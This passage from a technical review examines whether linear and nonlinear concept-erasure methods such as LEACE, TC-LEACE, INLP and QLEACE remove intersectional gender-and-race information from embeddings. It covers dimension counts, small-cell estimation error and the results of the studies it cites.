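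The residue is probably real but small, and it is the kind left by erasing one of two associated attributes and keeping the other. Marginal erasure removes both gender and race, which are usually much less strongly associated than tubes and collapsed lungs, so these figures can't be used to estimate interaction leakage between gender and race.

### Do real embeddings contain an interaction direction?

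After marginal erasure, a linear probe cannot recover any information about the combined groups if the interaction direction is zero or lies in the span of the gender and race directions. The published evidence on whether real embeddings meet either condition is indirect.

*Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* proposes what it calls the intersectional hypothesis, that bias against combined groups lies in the overlap of two subspaces, one made up of all the directions that encode gender bias and the other of all those that encode racial bias. If so, erasing either whole subspace would also remove all the combined bias.

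The method built on this idea, JoSEC, needs no word lists for combined groups. It pools the main directions of each subspace and uses their first principal component, which is the direction closest to all the subspaces at once. This direction always exists, even if the subspaces don't overlap.

The evidence that the two attributes' subspaces overlap is weak. The paper used word vectors trained on about 56 million sentences from Reddit. It reduced the subspaces to three dimensions and drew them as planes, which crossed along a line. But two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space always share at least a line, so the drawing would have looked similar for any two attributes. In the original space, with its many more dimensions, two planes generally meet only at the origin.

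A second test compared JoSEC's direction with a "ground-truth" subspace derived from names typical of each combined group, such as Aisha and Keisha for African American women. JoSEC's direction was more similar to this subspace than the gender subspace, the race subspace or random vectors were, but most of the similarities were close to zero, which the paper attributes partly to its small word lists. The result neither supports the hypothesis nor counts against it. Near-zero similarity between the ground truth and the gender and race subspaces would count against it if the ground truth were well estimated, since a direction inside a subspace should resemble it closely. But a direction estimated from a few names is noisy, and a noisy direction is nearly at right angles to almost everything.

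Third, removing JoSEC's direction reduced the average association between names from combined groups and stereotyped words, and did so more than removing a direction built from word lists for those same groups. This is useful for debiasing, but the average association can fall even when a probe could still easily separate the groups.

The argument for a separate direction starts from biases specific to Black women. The same paper gives the example of "hair weaves", which people associate with African American women but not with African Americans or women in general. It credits Guo and Caliskan with detecting such biases in embeddings and developing a test to measure them in models where a word's vector depends on its context. It defines such a bias as one that does not overlap with the biases of the constituent groups, which is in tension with a hypothesis that places the bias in their overlap.

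Finding biases of this type does not establish an interaction. Suppose a researcher counts an association as real when its score exceeds 1, and a word scores 0.7 for women and 0.7 for Black people. If the two effects add, the word scores 1.4 for Black women, so the association appears specific to them even though there is no interaction.

Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, measured how often a related rule misleads. Many audits of language models report an intersectional bias when a combined group lies further from a reference point than either attribute alone. Rahul and colleagues applied this rule to 738 combinations in each of 150 datasets that they had built to contain no interactions. The rule flagged an average of 66 combinations per dataset. Their own test, which compares each combination with the sum of its separate effects, flagged an average of 0.09.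 When they planted real interactions, their test detected 84% of them, while the usual rule detected 32%, even after they repaired its significance test.

For two attributes in a balanced sample, their measure equals the length of the interaction direction c defined earlier, with questionnaire answers in place of embedding coordinates. They used it to audit thirteen open language models. Each model answered 82 questionnaire items about each of 10,000 invented Indian people, who varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, caste and religion. On average, 3.0% of the combinations departed from the additive prediction. In every model, the largest departures involved gender identity and sexual orientation. A further test, which changed one person's attributes at a time, found an interaction between caste and class in twelve of the thirteen models.

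Interactions in these models seem to be real but uncommon. Rahul and colleagues did not include race, and the direction of the interactions changed with the wording of the prompt.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, compared how two identities combine in people's opinions and in language models' simulations of them. In fifteen waves of a large American opinion survey, the opinions of a group with two identities differed from the population average by roughly the sum of the two identities' separate shifts, with a median weight of 0.95 on each. They also prompted eight models to answer as members of the same groups. In 75% to 82% of cases, one identity alone explained the model's errors better than the sum of both. The models most reliably ignored race and religion.

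A model that keeps one identity and drops the other can produce an interaction, but that interaction may not survive erasure. Suppose a model answers as a woman for white women, as a man for white men, and as a Black person for both Black women and Black men. Its answers differ by gender only among white people, so the interaction c isn't zero. But this difference lies along the same line as the overall difference between women and men, so LEACE would remove it together with gender.

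Neither study examined the models' internal vectors. A model may represent race clearly in those vectors without race affecting its survey answers, and two sets of vectors can differ in an interaction that no survey question reveals. The survey result also concerns what Americans think, while an embedding of a biography depends on what people write about each other. The near-additive answers are a reason to expect a small interaction between gender and race in embeddings, but the AdS result of 9.1 points for combinations of age and gender is a reason not to assume it is zero.

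## Does erasing the combined gender-and-race label close the gap, and at what cost?

Erasing the combined label closes the gap for linear probes, at least on the data that the developer uses to fit the eraser. The developer gives LEACE one label with four values (Black woman, white woman, Black man and white man) instead of two labels with two values each. Erasing this label makes the four group means equal, which removes the interaction direction together with the gender and race effects. With two binary attributes, this removes only one more dimension than erasing gender and race separately. Getting the data is harder, because the developer needs people whose gender and race are both known, including enough Black women to estimate their mean.

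The guarantees and dimension counts below follow from the theorems in *LEACE*, not from experiments on gender and race. The closest measurements come from applying INLP to combined groups and from a variant of LEACE that erases one attribute within each value of another. In the INLP work, the researchers checked a classifier's errors but ran no probes.

### Equal means in every cell

The theorem in *LEACE* that equates linear guardedness with equal group means covers labels with any number of classes, written as one 0/1 column per class. Applied to the product label, LEACE therefore moves the means of all four cells to the overall mean μ. Three things follow for linear probes:

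- **Single cells.** Black women have the mean μ, and so does everybody else taken together. A linear probe for "Black woman" can't improve on a constant guess.
- **Unions of cells.** The women's mean is a weighted average of two cell means that both equal μ, so it is also μ. The same goes for men, for Black people, for white people, and for the exclusive-or group of Black women and white men.
- **Race within a gender.** Black women and white women have equal means, so a linear probe trained on women alone can't predict race. Gender among Black people is guarded in the same way.

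In the earlier three-coordinate example, marginal erasure did not change the third coordinate, and race could still be predicted among women with an AUROC of 0.92. Product-label LEACE also sets that coordinate to zero, so every AUROC becomes 0.50. The mean squared change to the vectors rises from 10 to 12, because the first two coordinates each have variance 5 and the third has variance 2.

The guarantee also holds when the sizes of the cells change, because any weighted average of four equal means is the same vector. With marginal erasure, an eraser that equalises the means for women and men in a population that is 80% white may no longer do so in one that is 50% white, even if each cell's mean stays the same. A developer who expects to use the vectors on a different population therefore has a reason to prefer the product label, even without any interest in Black women as a group.

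As with ordinary LEACE, the guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear probes, and the share of people who score above a threshold can still differ between cells if scores are more spread out in some cells than in others.

### Counting dimensions

LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions to erase a label with k classes. Each class contributes one vector, its mean minus the overall mean, but these vectors add up to zero when weighted by class size, so the last one is a combination of the others. The measured counts are consistent with this limit, as *LEACE* reports 17 dimensions for 18 part-of-speech tags and *TEMPER* reports at most three for four ethnic groups.

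With k₁ genders and k₂ races, erasing each attribute on its own removes (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1) dimensions, while erasing the combined label removes k₁k₂ − 1. The difference is (k₁ − 1)(k₂ − 1), the number of independent interaction directions.

| Attributes | Cells | Marginal erasure | Product label | Interaction directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two genders, two races | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Two genders, four ethnic groups | 8 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
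| Two genders, five races | 10 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Four binary attributes | 16 | 4 | 15 | 11 |
| Ten binary attributes | 1,024 | 10 | 1,023 | 1,013 |

For gender and race, these numbers are small compared with the 768 coordinates of a BERT vector, but they grow quickly as attributes are added. *Balancing out Bias* (2021), a paper on fairer training for text classifiers, proposes a simple extension to several attributes that treats each combination of demographic groups as a class, and notes that k binary attributes give 2ᵏ classes. Ten attributes would give 1,024 classes, and erasing the combined label could then require removing more dimensions than BERT's vectors have, which would leave nothing.

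### Erasing only some of the interactions

A developer can also erase the separate gender and race labels along with only the combinations that matter most. LEACE accepts any vector of labels, so each added combination needs only one more column. With two genders and five races, the labels would have one column for "woman", four for the races and one for "Black woman". Erasing them takes six dimensions, compared with nine for erasing every combination.

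The extra column constrains the means of several groups. If Black people as a whole and Black women both have the mean μ, then Black men must have it too. Subtracting in the same way shows that women who aren't Black have the mean μ as a group, and so do men who aren't Black. Asian women and white women, for example, can still have different means, because the six columns constrain only the average across women who aren't Black.

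With two binary attributes, erasing the columns "woman", "Black" and "Black woman" is the same as product-label erasure and removes just as much, because the three columns completely determine a person's combined gender-and-race group. Erasing only the interaction direction would not help either, since a probe could still identify Black women by adding the ordinary gender and race effects.

For longer lists of attributes, a natural compromise is to erase every attribute and every pair but ignore combinations of three or more. Ten binary attributes have 45 pairs, so this removes 55 dimensions instead of the 1,023 needed for all combinations. Linear probes could then no longer identify Black women, but they might still identify older Black women. Pairs are also much easier to estimate, because each of the four groups in a pair contains a quarter of the people on average, while each of the 1,024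 full combinations contains about one in a thousand.

### What the task loses

How much an edit harms task performance depends more on whether the task uses the erased dimensions than on how many are erased. In the concept-scrubbing experiment in *LEACE*, erasing part of speech more than doubled LLaMA 7B's text-prediction loss, but deleting random subspaces of the same size left the loss unchanged.

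He et al. explain when linear erasure greatly weakens predictions of another label. In their X-ray study, 88% of the images with a chest tube show pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), compared with 11% of the others. Suppose a linear score for pneumothorax is higher by d when the condition is present and doesn't otherwise depend on the tube. The average score is then 0.77d higher for images with a tube. Erasing the tube label makes the two averages equal, so it lowers the scores of images with a tube by 0.77d relative to images without one that have the same diagnosis. A patient with both the condition and a tube then scores only 0.23d above a patient with neither.

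The linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.61 for telling patients with a pneumothorax and a tube from patients with neither. It fell less, from 0.89 to 0.81, for patients with a pneumothorax but no tube.

The same argument applies to erasing gender and race for a hiring task. Erasing the product label requires the average task score to be equal in all four cells, so wherever the cells differ in how often their members belong to an occupation, the eraser has to shift the scores to offset that difference. Marginal erasure already has this drawback for differences between women and men or between Black and white people. Erasing the product label extends it to any difference specific to a combination of gender and race.

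### TC-LEACE: erasing gender within race

He and colleagues propose a way to avoid most of this loss when one of the two labels should stay readable. Their eraser, Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), removes the sensitive attribute within each value of the other label. When gender is the sensitive attribute and race is the label to keep, TC-LEACE uses the LEACE formula with a different projection, onto the whitened versions of k_B and k_W, the covariances between the representation and gender among Black people and among white people. These span at most two directions. The developer needs both labels to fit the map, but then applies the same map to everyone, including people without labels.

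When the cell means are split into their four parts, k_B is proportional to a + c and k_W to a − c, whatever the cell sizes. TC-LEACE therefore removes the gender effect a and the interaction c, and keeps the race effect b except where it overlaps with them. If the developer then refits an ordinary LEACE eraser for race, this removes b too. The result is exactly product-label LEACE, which removes two dimensions for gender within race and one for race.

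When gender and race are associated, skipping that step leaves gender predictable to the extent that race implies it. On the fitting data, the covariance between the edited vectors and gender equals their covariance with race multiplied by w_B − w_W, the share of women among Black people minus the share among white people. He and colleagues accept this because it only amounts to imputing gender from race.

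On the chest X-rays, with embeddings from RAD-DINO, they measured the following AUROCs for new patients:

| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, better of two attackers | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

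With TC-LEACE, the linear probe's loss on the task shrank from 0.176 to 0.042, while conditional leakage stayed about the same (a difference of −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.021 to 0.014). TC-LEACE erases the tube within each diagnosis, but most of the leakage was nonlinear, which neither eraser addresses. The linear part should have vanished but didn't, because the eraser had to estimate one of its two directions from only about 100 images.

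When He and colleagues repeated their follow-up analysis with TC-LEACE, again fitting the eraser on the embeddings to be released, the linear attacker scored 0.502 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.483 among those with one, down from 0.564 and 0.530 with LEACE. As the theorem predicts, with little estimation error, erasing within each group removes the linear leakage that global erasure leaves. The neural network attacker still reached 0.655.

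In two other image models, TC-LEACE similarly avoided about three quarters of the linear loss on the task. But their conditional AUROCs were slightly higher after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, by 0.025 and 0.023, and both intervals exclude zero.

An eraser that looks stricter can make an attribute easier to detect. Orthogonalization, an existing proposal for medical embeddings, uses each person's label to subtract the average difference between people with and without the attribute. Much of the difference between patients with and without a tube comes from the diagnosis, so subtracting all of it from a patient with a tube overshoots and creates a new difference from others with the same diagnosis. After orthogonalization, a neural network's conditional AUROC for the tube rose from 0.877 to 0.944.

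Since gender and race are usually less strongly associated, keeping race readable should avoid less task loss. Results on the 85 pairs of face attributes are consistent with this. In the most strongly associated third, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the task loss that comes from comparing people who differ in the erased attribute. Over all pairs, the improvement did not pass the test that He and colleagues had fixed in advance, once they corrected for the number of comparisons. In the most weakly associated third, TC-LEACE did slightly worse than LEACE, by 0.0003 to 0.0009 in AUROC, which they attribute to removing two directions instead of one. This small difference is encouraging for somebody considering the product label, as it suggests that erasing one more direction lowers AUROC on a typical linear task by less than 0.001.

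### INLP on eighty groups

The idea of erasing combined groups is older than LEACE. In 2021, Subramanian and colleagues extended INLP to several attributes and asked whether it matters which groups the classifiers learn to recognise. They compared three definitions, shown here for gender and race:

- **Independent groups** are women, men, white people and people of colour. They overlap, and there are two for each binary attribute.
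- **Intersectional groups** are the four cells. In general there are 2ᵏ for k binary attributes.
- **Gerrymandering groups** are all of the above, eight in this case. Each attribute is either fixed at one of its two values or left open, which gives 3ᵏ − 1 groups once the whole population is left out.

Their first dataset consists of English tweets, about 23,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. Each tweet has a label for hate speech and four binary labels for its author: gender, age, race (white or other) and location (in the United States or elsewhere). The four attributes give 16 cells and 80 gerrymandering groups.

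The combined projection described earlier removes one dimension per classifier in each round, so with 80 groups it removed 80 dimensions per round. After four rounds, the hate speech classifier's performance collapsed. Subramanian and colleagues instead computed the first principal component of the stacked weights, the single direction they share most, and projected out only that before training the classifiers again. This made the trade-off between accuracy and fairness much more gradual.

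INLP, not the number of groups, caused the collapse. All 80 groups are unions of the same 16 cells, so equalising the 16 cell means guards all of them, and LEACE can do that in one step by removing at most 15 dimensions. Separately trained logistic regressions can still point in 80 different directions, partly because each has its own estimation error.

The second dataset contains biographies of nurses and surgeons from the collection by De-Arteaga and colleagues. It pairs gender with economic status instead of race. Subramanian and colleagues labeled whether each person came from a wealthy country by linking the places and institutions in the biography's first sentence to Wikipedia articles. In a manual check of more than 200 biographies, 93% of these labels were correct.

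For both datasets, they measured how far each gerrymandering group's true positive rate was from the overall rate, and took the average and the largest of these gaps. They also trained models with a constraint that directly limits the gaps during training. For each model, the table shows test data results for the fairest version that stayed within 10% of the original performance on the development data.

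| Model and grouping | Hate speech F1 | Average gap | Largest gap | Occupation F1 | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.806 | 0.102 | 0.338 | 0.955 | 0.100 | 0.350 |
| INLP, independent | 0.732 | 0.076 | 0.242 | 0.949 | 0.087 | 0.291 |
| INLP, intersectional | 0.736 | 0.064 | 0.258 | 0.956 | 0.090 | 0.313 |
| INLP, gerrymandering | 0.737 | 0.054 | 0.199 | 0.904 | 0.088 | 0.224 |
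| Constrained, independent | 0.724 | 0.031 | 0.274 | 0.940 | 0.028 | 0.102 |
| Constrained, intersectional | 0.746 | 0.043 | 0.172 | 0.908 | 0.028 | 0.110 |
| Constrained, gerrymandering | 0.715 | 0.047 | 0.150 | 0.905 | 0.035 | 0.137 |

For hate speech, the average gap after INLP fell from 0.076 to 0.064 and then 0.054 as the groups became finer. For occupations, the grouping made no difference to the average. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that INLP benefits from combined groups, but the support for this is mixed. With an allowance of 5%, the average gap for hate speech rose as the groups became finer, from 0.079 to 0.083 and then 0.086. Judged by the largest gap, the gerrymandering groups did best in three of the four comparisons, although for occupations F1 fell too. None of the figures is reported with an interval.

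The constrained models had smaller average gaps than INLP in every comparison, and they did nearly as well without the combined groups. They have an advantage because their training constrains the same quantity that the test measures. But they require training the classifier from scratch, whereas INLP edits existing representations.

These gaps are weak evidence of what a probe could find. Subramanian and colleagues did not report probes for the cells after debiasing, and a gap in true positive rates can persist or grow after perfect linear erasure. For example, in the occupation data, about 90% of the surgeons are men and 87% of the nurses are women. If the two occupations were equally common, 87% of the men and 10% of the women would be surgeons, a difference of 0.77, the same as for the chest tubes. A linear score that guards gender would then have to rank male surgeons well below female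 surgeons. A classifier that had favoured men could then favour women by a similar amount.

*A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) calls this the earliest work on debiasing language models along intersectional lines and says it shows that methods based on independent groups are prone to gerrymandering. The hate speech figures at the 10% allowance fit that summary, but the occupation figures don't. The results for the constrained models don't fit it either, because the independent groups gave the lowest average gap for hate speech.

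### A later test of the same method

In *Fair Without Leveling Down*, Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) tested the extended INLP again on the same hate speech corpus and three other datasets. One was CelebA, where the task was to predict smiling and the protected attributes were sex, youth, attractiveness and pale skin. The other two came from 8,502 free-text answers, scored for anxiety and numeracy, by people who also gave their gender, race, age and income. They compared INLP with three other debiasing methods, including adversarial training, and with a model that had no debiasing.

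They were looking for levelling down, which happens when a method narrows the gap between groups by making some groups worse off. A measure based only on gaps would rate a model that recognises 50% of the worst-off group and 60% of the best-off group above one that recognises 65% and 95%, although the second is better for both groups.

INLP made little difference by this standard. On CelebA, the false positive rate of the worst-off combined group was 0.34 with INLP and 0.36 without debiasing (each ± 0.04), and the best-off group's rate rose from 0.08 to 0.09. On the anxiety data, the worst-off group's rate was 0.49 with INLP and 0.50 without. Balanced accuracy barely changed on either dataset.

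Every method did worse as more attributes were combined. On CelebA, the best method's advantage over the unconstrained model for the worst-off group fell from 0.26 with one protected attribute to 0.03 with four. Maheshwari and colleagues attribute the worst-off group's declining results to having fewer training examples per group.

Maheshwari and colleagues retested the method but did not compare INLP on independent groups with INLP on combined ones. Apart from the original study, only the Utrecht thesis makes that comparison for INLP, and its results varied with the order of erasure. Both the original study and the Maheshwari study measured a classifier's errors, and neither trained probes on the edited vectors.

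### Too few people in the smallest cell

Groups shrink as attributes are combined, which is a problem for any method that works with combinations. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, treat this as one of three main difficulties in moving from one attribute to several. It affects product-label LEACE because the eraser removes the directions between the estimated cell means, and the estimate for a small cell is mostly noise.

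Take the difference between the means of Black and white women, in whitened coordinates, and let D be its true squared length. With n₁ Black women and n₂ white women in the fitting data and d coordinates, sampling error adds a random vector with a squared length of about

N = d(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

In a space with many dimensions, this random vector is nearly at right angles to the true difference. The estimated direction therefore captures only a share D/(D + N) of D, and erasing it leaves

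D·N/(D + N).

If the true difference is large, the remainder is close to N, which agrees with the approximation He and colleagues give for erasure within a group. If the true difference is small, nearly all of the difference remains. This is a problem here because the survey evidence suggests that interactions between gender and race are small.

Suppose there are 768 coordinates and the combined groups have the same shares as in the earlier unequal population (8% Black women, 40% white women). Suppose also that Black and white women differ by one standard deviation in a direction that no other comparison helps to locate. The last two columns give the best AUROC that a linear score for race among women could reach on new people.

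| People in the fitting data | Black women | N | AUROC before erasure | AUROC after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 320 | 2.88 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 40,000 | 3,200 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 400,000 | 32,000 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

With 4,000 people, erasing the product label would barely reduce this difference on new data, even though the four cell means are identical on the fitting data. These figures are calculated upper limits, which real attackers don't reach. In the X-ray study, the eraser's rare group had about 100 positive images, and the same formula gives an upper limit of 0.97 AUROC for a group that size. The linear attacker had about a quarter as many such images to learn from and reached 0.651. After ordinary LEACE, it reached only 0.608 in the same group. This is the clearest measured case of a small cell making an eraser designed for combinations less effective.

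Repeating the same Black women several times in the fitting data doesn't help, because N depends on the number of different people. Three other remedies do:

- **Fit the eraser on the vectors to be released**, as He and colleagues did in their follow-up analysis. This works for a fixed collection whose custodian knows everybody's labels, but not for people who arrive later.
- **Reduce the number of coordinates first.** With 22 coordinates, as in the truncated face embeddings of *TEMPER*, N would be 0.08 with only 4,000 people. The truncation itself cost those embeddings a good part of their usefulness for recognising faces.
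- **Erase fewer combinations**, so that each column rests on a larger group.

He and colleagues required at least 50 people in each cell before fitting an eraser. By the formula above, this minimum prevents only the worst failures, since N is still more than 15 with 50 Black women and 768 coordinates.

### People whose gender and race are both known

Erasing the product label requires texts labeled for both gender and race, whereas marginal erasure can use a separate dataset for each attribute. Many text collections record neither attribute, or only gender. *Balancing out Bias* lists missing demographic labels as a limitation of this family of methods, including INLP, and uses only attributes that people had stated themselves. Subramanian and colleagues could keep only tweets whose authors had all four labels.

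The developer needs the labels only to fit the eraser, which is then a fixed affine map that works on people whose gender and race are unknown. The developer could therefore fit it on a modest sample of volunteers who state both and apply it to a much larger collection, if the volunteers' cell means resemble everyone else's and the smallest cell is large enough.

Another option is to infer the missing labels, as Subramanian and colleagues did for economic status. If the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's true cell, each labelled group's mean is a mixture of the true cells' means. As long as these mixtures are distinct enough that the true means could be recovered from them, their differences span the same directions as the true differences. With unlimited data, LEACE would then still erase exactly the right subspace. With limited data, the mixing shrinks the differences but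 not the noise, so the developer needs data from more people.

Labelling mistakes that depend on the text are worse. A program that infers race from names or neighbourhoods will label some Black women as white because their biographies lack the cues it uses. The resulting groups differ in those cues as well as in race, so an eraser fitted to them would remove the cues but might miss what distinguishes the mislabelled women. A probe trained on the same labels would not reveal this, so the check needs at least a small test set in which people have stated their own gender and race.

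## Do quadratic and other nonlinear erasers remove what linear erasure leaves?

Nonlinear erasers can reduce even a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender or race to close to chance, though they usually do some damage to the rest of the representation. But if the eraser treats gender and race as separate labels, information about their interaction can remain, however powerful the eraser is, because only erasing the product label targets that interaction directly.

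The main experiments on QLEACE, LEOPARD, Obliviator, MANCE and a conditional encoder–decoder from October 2026 all erase one attribute at a time, so how these methods would affect gender and race together has to be inferred from their formulas.

### How strong the eraser is, and which label it targets

A developer separately chooses what the eraser equalises between groups and which groups it compares. The eraser can equalise only the groups' means, as LEACE does, their means and covariances, or their whole distributions. It can compare women with men and Black people with white people, or it can compare the four combinations of gender and race.

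| What the eraser equalises | Gender and race as separate labels | Product label |
|---|---|---|
| Means | No linear probe predicts gender or race | No linear probe predicts any cell, or race among women |
| Means and covariances | No quadratic probe predicts gender or race | No quadratic probe predicts any cell, or race among women |
| Whole distribution | No probe of any kind predicts gender or race, but up to one bit about the cell can remain | No probe of any kind learns anything about the cell, even if it already knows the person's gender |

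A quadratic probe computes its score from the coordinates and their squares and products. The guarantees for linear and quadratic probes are again relative to a constant guess under a convex loss.

In every row, erasing the product label gives at least as much protection as erasing the separate labels, because women are a mixture of two gender-race cells, and so are Black people. Using a stronger eraser does not make up for erasing the separate labels instead of the product label. The strength of the eraser still matters, because LEACE on the product label can leave gender readable by a neural network.

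The exclusive-or bit from earlier shows why a stronger eraser isn't enough by itself. The bit's whole distribution is already the same for women and men, and for Black and white people, so an eraser that matches distributions or trains a network to predict gender or race finds nothing to remove. But if LEACE, the weakest eraser in the table, is given the product label, it removes all the information in the bit by replacing it with ½ for everybody.

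### QLEACE

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem behind LEACE from linear to polynomial probes. A polynomial probe of degree N cannot improve on a constant guess if the average of every product of up to N coordinates is the same in each group. For N = 2, this requires the groups to have equal means and covariances.

Their eraser, QLEACE, gives each group its own affine map. Let m and Σ be the mean and covariance matrix of the group, and let m̄ and Σ̄ be the shared targets. The map is

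T(x) = A(x − m) + m̄, with A = Σ^(−1/2) (Σ^(1/2) Σ̄ Σ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ^(−1/2).

The formula comes from optimal transport, which studies how to turn one distribution into another while moving the points as little as possible. Quirke and Belrose prove that, with the right target mean and covariance, the formula equalises the groups' means and covariances with the smallest possible mean squared change to the vectors. The target mean is the weighted average of the group means. The target covariance usually has no simple formula, so an iterative algorithm computes it.

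Suppose the data have one coordinate, on which women have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, men have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, and the groups are equally large. The target for both groups is then a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. To reach it, QLEACE doubles each woman's distance from the women's mean, reduces each man's distance from the men's mean by a third, and centres both groups on 1. A woman and a man who both start at 0 end up at −3 and 1, respectively.

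A practical drawback of QLEACE is that it requires a group label for every person whose vector it edits, whereas LEACE requires labels only for fitting. A hiring tool that used QLEACE on the four combined gender and race groups would first need every applicant's gender and race, either reported or guessed.

Quirke and Belrose offer an approximation, ALF-QLEACE (approximate label-free QLEACE), that needs no labels for new people because it applies the same projection to everyone. It applies LEACE, finds the group whose covariance matrix differs most from the average, and removes the direction in which that difference is largest. Then it recomputes the matrices and repeats. Some quadratic information remains unless the method removes many directions.

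### QLEACE applied to gender and race

QLEACE for gender cannot remove any information about race among women. It applies the same map to all women, and that map is invertible when the covariance matrices have full rank, as the theorem assumes. Anyone who knows that a person is a woman can therefore undo it. In this respect QLEACE is weaker than LEACE, which deletes a direction for everyone and may delete some information about race in doing so.

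Erasing gender and race in sequence is also less safe with QLEACE than with LEACE. After LEACE has erased race, a later affine edit cannot bring race back, because it applies the same map to everyone. QLEACE applies different maps to women and men, which can turn an interaction between gender and race into an ordinary race signal.

For example, suppose there are four equally large cells and a single coordinate. Its mean is +0.5 for Black women and white men, and −0.5 for white women and Black men. Its standard deviation is 2 among women and 1 among men. QLEACE for race changes nothing, because Black and white people both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2.5. QLEACE for gender then multiplies the women's values by 0.75 and the men's by 1.5, so that both have a standard deviation of 1.5. The mean becomes 0.375 for Black women and −0.75 for Black men, which makes it −0.19 for Black people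 overall and +0.19 for white people. A linear probe can now predict race, even though the developer has already erased it.

Giving QLEACE the four cells as one label avoids both problems. In the earlier example with three coordinates, the noise is the same in every cell, so QLEACE uses each person's cell label only to subtract that cell's mean. The cells then have identical distributions, and no probe can tell them apart. QLEACE keeps all three coordinates, and its mean squared change is 9, compared with 12 for LEACE on the product label.

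In real data, the covariances of the cells will differ too, and the developer has to estimate them. LEACE needs one mean vector from each cell, which is 768 numbers for BERT, and one covariance matrix estimated from all the data. QLEACE also needs a separate covariance matrix for each cell, with 768 × 769 / 2 = 295,296 distinct entries. The developer therefore has to estimate 296,064 numbers from the rarest cell's data instead of 768.

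If 8% of 4,000 people are Black women, the developer has 320 vectors for that cell. Their covariance matrix has a rank of at most 319, so the formula for A doesn't work. The formula requires at least 769 Black women, or about 9,600 people in total, and far more to be accurate. The table uses the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory to show how much the estimated variances would differ by direction if the true variance were 1 in every direction.

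| People in the fitting data | Black women | Estimated variances, 768 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 320 | Some are zero, so the map is undefined |
| 40,000 | 3,200 | 0.26 to 2.22 |
| 400,000 | 32,000 | 0.71 to 1.33 |

QLEACE would correct for these chance differences as if they were real. In new data, Black women's vectors would then have a different covariance matrix from everyone else's, which a quadratic probe could detect. Reducing the vectors to 22 coordinates, as *TEMPER* did with face embeddings, would lower the number of estimates per cell to 275 but make the vectors somewhat less useful.

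### What quadratic erasure did in experiments

Quirke and Belrose tested QLEACE on small photographs, not on people or text. They erased the class (such as "ship") from the photographs and trained new networks to predict it from the edited images. They used description length to measure how hard the class was to learn, and a higher number means it was harder. The table gives their results for the CIFAR-10 images after normalisation.

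| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.08 |

QLEACE made learning much harder than LEACE did for the two simple networks. But it made the class far easier for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, to learn than in the original images, an effect Quirke and Belrose call backfiring. On the QLEACE images, ConvNeXt and Swin learned slowly for about sixteen passes through the data, then improved abruptly and ended with a lower loss than on unedited images. QLEACE backfired even for some small perceptrons on another dataset.

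Their explanation is that QLEACE adds information about the label. Pixel values lie between fixed limits, so all images occupy the same box. QLEACE stretches this box into a different shape for each class, and a flexible network can learn the shapes. Something similar could happen with text. BERT normalises its final vectors, so they all lie on one curved surface, and QLEACE on the four cells would move each cell to a different surface. Means and covariances would match across cells, but a network might recognise the cell from the surface.

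ALF-QLEACE cannot backfire in this way, because it applies the same edit to every example. Although it begins with LEACE, it slowed learning less than LEACE alone in most of Quirke and Belrose's experiments. They suspect that removing the directions of highest variance helps networks learn, much as data augmentation does, but a test was inconclusive. QLEACE and ALF-QLEACE also made the images hard to recognise, whereas LEACE barely changed their appearance. Quirke and Belrose advise caution with all the quadratic methods and consider LEACE the reliable method.

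The best evidence on covariances in language models comes from *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026), which erased gender, sycophancy and safety, one at a time, from thirteen models (39 combinations of model and concept). After LEACE, a neural probe was on average 18.6 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the majority. Adding a projection that removes the two leading directions in which the groups' covariances differ lowered that margin to 8.9 points, so a small, label-free quadratic step removed about half of what LEACE left. The other half lay in smaller covariance differences or in more complicated patterns.

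### Kernels and density matching

In 2022, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues made an early attempt to go beyond linear erasure. Their method, kernelised erasure, maps each vector to a much longer list of nonlinear features, such as products of coordinates, and erases the concept linearly there. A kernel is a function that gives the dot product of two such lists without computing the lists themselves. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that this method stops only probes that are linear in the chosen features, so a probe that combines the features nonlinearly can still recover the concept. Kernelised erasure can use a four-valued label, since linear erasers accept one, but Akbari and colleagues tested the related method kSAL only on single binary attributes.

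LEOPARD, the method of *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learns an orthogonal projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions, and adjusts it until the groups' whole projected distributions look alike. It compares the distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, the distance between the groups' average kernel features. With a Gaussian kernel, this distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. The better version first equalises the groups' means with an orthogonal form of LEACE.

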